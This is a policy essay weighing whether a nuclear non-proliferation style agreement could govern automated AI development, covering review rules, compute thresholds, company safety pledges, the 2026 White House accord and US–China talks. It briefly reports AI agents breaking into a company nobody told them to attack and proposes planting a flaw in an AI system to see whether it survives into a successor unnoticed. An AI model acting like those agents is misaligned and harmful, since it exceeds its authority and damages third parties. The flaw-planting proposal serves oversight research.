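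Earthquakes and nuclear tests gave the seismologists signals to practise on, whether or not governments cooperated. Designers of AI verification have no natural supply of violations, so they need the contests to provide staged ones.

Other preparations are easy to make now but would be hard to make later. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors could one day enter without seeing that equipment. Companies and governments are already choosing sites for new data centres, and they can't easily move one after building it on a military base.

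## Could a limited AI agreement make restraint the expected behaviour?

The NPT probably encouraged restraint by drawing a line between permitted and forbidden acts, reassuring states about their rivals, offering benefits to those that held back, and giving governments forums where they could demand explanations.

A specific rule can help show whether the same could work for AI. Suppose the United States and China agreed that an outside reviewer must examine the plan and its safeguards before any developer lets AI systems create a more capable AI system entirely on their own, from choosing the experiments to testing the result. Without this rule, people might lose track of how each generation of AI differs from the last, and a dangerous flaw could pass unnoticed from one to the next.

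### Where to draw the line

Even a crude nuclear weapon changes a state's position in the world, so there is a dividing line between states that have one and states that don't. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no such line, because its strategic value rises continuously.

Automation is also a matter of degree. A company could escape a ban on "fully" automated development by employing someone to approve an AI system's decisions, even if that person approved 480 in an eight-hour day and had one minute for each. A safer rule would require a review whenever AI systems do most of the research for a large training run. Anyone could then ask whether the review took place before the run began, and the answer would be yes or no.

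Negotiators would still have to agree on what counts as large. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals whose lowest compute thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. One proposal would review the threshold at least once a year, and other researchers suggest doing so every couple of months. If the threshold moved that often, it would be hard for people to be shocked when somebody crossed it.

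The nuclear line is partly the result of good drafting, though. The NPT bans "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, so a member could not test a bomb and call it peaceful, as India did from outside the treaty. AI negotiators could also choose a line because it is easy to see, even if it permits some dangerous work, as the NPT permits uranium enrichment.

It is less clear what the reviewer should decide. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which an international network of such institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. That would go much further than requiring review, and rivals would have to trust the institutes' judgement.

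### Would assurance about rivals be enough?

If the values from the nuclear example applied to AI, each rival would get 10 if both held back, 4 if both went ahead, and 0 for holding back alone. But automating alone might be worth 12, because a lead in AI brings profits as well as power. Assurance that the other side will hold back would then be useless, because automating would still be worth more than restraint.

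Now suppose a rival comes to believe that unreviewed automation has a 25 percent chance of ending in a disaster that wipes out the gains. Automating alone is then worth 9, and both automating is worth 3 to each. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and automating is worth 9*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p* is above three-quarters, and inspections could raise *p* above that level. But a government that puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent still values automating alone at 10.8, more than the 10 it would get from mutual restraint, so it automates whatever it expects the other side to do.

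Boudreaux and colleagues similarly argue, in the 2025 RAND report that Hatz summarises, that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in limiting the bomb's spread. They think an AI agreement will become possible only once there is a common idea of "AI stability".

The timing of the NPT fits this argument. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* dates the start of serious negotiations to 1965, when each superpower could already devastate the other. But China had tested a bomb the year before, and Moscow was worried about West Germany. Fear of third countries may have mattered more than the superpowers' fear of each other. If so, the United States and China could cooperate to keep dangerous AI from others without feeling equally vulnerable to each other. They don't clearly share an interest in doing so now, because Chinese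 companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

Some strategists think mutual vulnerability in AI already exists. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal that Hatz also reviews, each power would hold back because its rivals could sabotage any project that threatened to dominate them. A RAND researcher replies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this threat is not credible, because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. A threat of sabotage would also give both sides a reason to hide their data centres, which would make inspection harder.

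Governments also disagree about the danger itself. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) pointed out that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do, whereas there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 has since shown that AI agents can break into a company that nobody told them to attack, which is evidence of a real problem but falls far short of evidence of a catastrophe.

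Experiments might narrow the disagreement. Scholefield and colleagues cite a researcher named Righetti, who notes that a model can answer biology questions without being able to help a novice make a weapon. He recommends first identifying results that would convince policymakers, then designing tests to look for them, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts with AI could make a bioweapon. For automated development, researchers could plant a flaw in an AI system, have it build a successor, and see whether the flaw survives and whether reviewers notice.

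### Who would give something up?

Most members of the NPT agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for the promise of civilian nuclear technology. A review rule would restrain the countries and companies that are ahead, so its closest equivalent in the NPT is Article VI, the duty to negotiate on disarmament. That duty has a much weaker record than the ban on acquiring weapons.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager propose an arrangement they call NPT+, which is closer to the original bargain. According to Hatz, it would limit the spread of advanced AI, set norms for its use and give other countries a share of the benefits. The three recognise that this could divide the world into haves and have-nots, a complaint made about the NPT since it began. It would also do little about automated development in the leading companies.

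Those companies would need a different reward. A bomb earns its owner no money, but AI that can do research may be the most valuable product a developer could have. Governments could limit the legal liability of companies that undergo review, or buy AI only from them. Each company would also lose less by delaying if its competitors had to wait too, though that again depends on whether foreign competitors wait.

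Neither leading state has renounced anything comparable. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports President Trump saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI). Chinese institutions seem keener on international rules. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a largely Chinese group of experts led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) calls for a system centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking. But supporting a UN framework does not commit China to any particular limit on its developers. The superpowers gave up none of their bombs in 1968 either, but the NPT's main rule could work without them doing so.

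### A promise that nobody else could enforce

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Under the new condition, the promise no longer applies in a close race, when a pause would set a company back most and companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic's position is not unreasonable, because if one careful developer stops and the others continue, the most capable systems will come from companies that take less care. In terms of the example above, Anthropic had little reason to think that *p* was high. But the change also showed other developers that a company may drop its pledge to pause when pausing would put it at a disadvantage.

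Anthropic could change its policy whenever it liked, whereas a state that leaves the NPT has to give notice and reasons. That requirement did not stop North Korea from leaving, but it gave other governments time to respond and a text to argue about. Developers could do something similar without a treaty by promising to notify competitors and the government before weakening a safety commitment. A company that feared being undercut could then at least ask the others what they would do if it kept its commitment.

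### Start small, or wait for a crisis?

Supporters of a modest agreement can point to the ozone treaty, which first required a 50 percent cut and was strengthened to a phase-out within three years. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a Finnish briefing paper, credits the NPT with helping to stigmatise nuclear weapons and says global frameworks are needed to morally discourage dangerous AI development. Even a narrow rule would give officials practice in asking companies for explanations, and companies practice in providing them.

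A weak commitment risks replacing a stronger one. The 1963 test ban, which left out underground explosions, removed most of the fallout that had frightened the public, and pressure for a complete ban weakened. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain went on testing underground for more than 25 years. The treaty was still worth having, because negotiators had failed to agree on anything stronger, but it contained no timetable for going further. A small AI agreement would need regular reviews like those of the ozone treaty, probably at much shorter intervals.

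In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that governments will agree on much before advanced AI has caused visible trouble. His precedent is the naval arms race that continued after the First World War despite its cost. It stopped in 1922 with the Washington Naval Treaty, when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships.

Leicht sees no such opening for AI. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, and inspections would expose secrets that both powers guard. Many governments also gave AI so little attention that they hardly bargained over their place in the American diffusion rule. Governments that do negotiate may change their view of the problem before they finish. The EU's AI Act began as technical product regulation and almost failed once AI became a political issue. Leicht therefore recommends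 drafting narrow proposals that leaders can adopt, whole or in part, during a crisis.

Events in 2026 fit this account fairly well. Within three months of the attack on Hugging Face, American companies had signed a safety accord and the United States and China had agreed to talk, though it is unclear how much the attack contributed to either. Both agreements were narrow, and neither came from the elaborate treaty proposals researchers had published.

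Leicht's historical examples also show a weakness of waiting. Japan left the naval treaty in 1936. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, and Leicht, who considers that deal the best model for AI, accepts that its collapse is a warning. An agreement that depends on a brief overlap of interests can end when that overlap does, whereas the NPT had inspectors, export laws and officials to keep it going. Waiting for a crisis also assumes that people will be able to recover from it, which those who worry about automated AI development doubt.

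### The commitments of 2026

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he promised to admit outside evaluators, also proposed global cooperation and coordination between companies on the pace of progress, but Anthropic made no commitment of its own on either. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and that Elon Musk, who runs a competing developer, wrote "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and noted that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, called for a change from the industry's "default path", VOA reports.

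The proposal for coordination has not yet led anyone to slow down. It could also conflict with competition law, since regulators usually object when competitors agree to hold back their products. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has already warned companies against using safety to lobby for rules that keep others out, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

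The White House accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Six companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls on models during training and use, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to review the audits and ensure problems are fixed. None of these checks limits what a company may develop. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement.

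The accord has since become more specific. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By then they also "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but will find it harder to judge the standards, which are internal.

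The government could make the accord stricter. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported the day after the signing that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. A federal task force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, just after the companies' deadlines. Existing law might also help. The FTC is investigating AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices and has long punished companies for breaking their own privacy promises. It could perhaps treat broken safety promises the same way, although companies might respond by promising less.

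In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say whether the alert channel was working (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

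Bessent said Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, agreeing that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the meeting included this. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance.

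Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included that in their official accounts. The new understanding covers much more but is less firmly recorded.

| Commitment | What it requires | If someone breaks it | A possible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Let outside evaluators work inside the company | Bad publicity | Other developers do the same, or a law requires it |
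| White House accord | Four layers of checks at six companies | No formal penalty | Publish the auditors' findings |
| US–China dialogue and alert channel | Talk, and report serious incidents | No known penalty | Define a serious incident and set a deadline for reporting it |
| Trump–Xi understanding | Involve humans in major military decisions | No known penalty | Put it in writing and define its terms |

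The review rule could start as an addition to the White House accord. Each company's auditor would report whether AI systems had done most of the research for a large training run and, if so, whether anyone outside the company had examined the plan beforehand. If the companies published these findings, any company that had skipped the review would have to explain why.

Extending the rule to China would be harder. The dialogue's plans concern tests before release, but automated development happens inside a company long before it has anything to release. Governments could add automated development to the agenda without agreeing on a limit, and begin by telling each other what reviews their developers already undergo.
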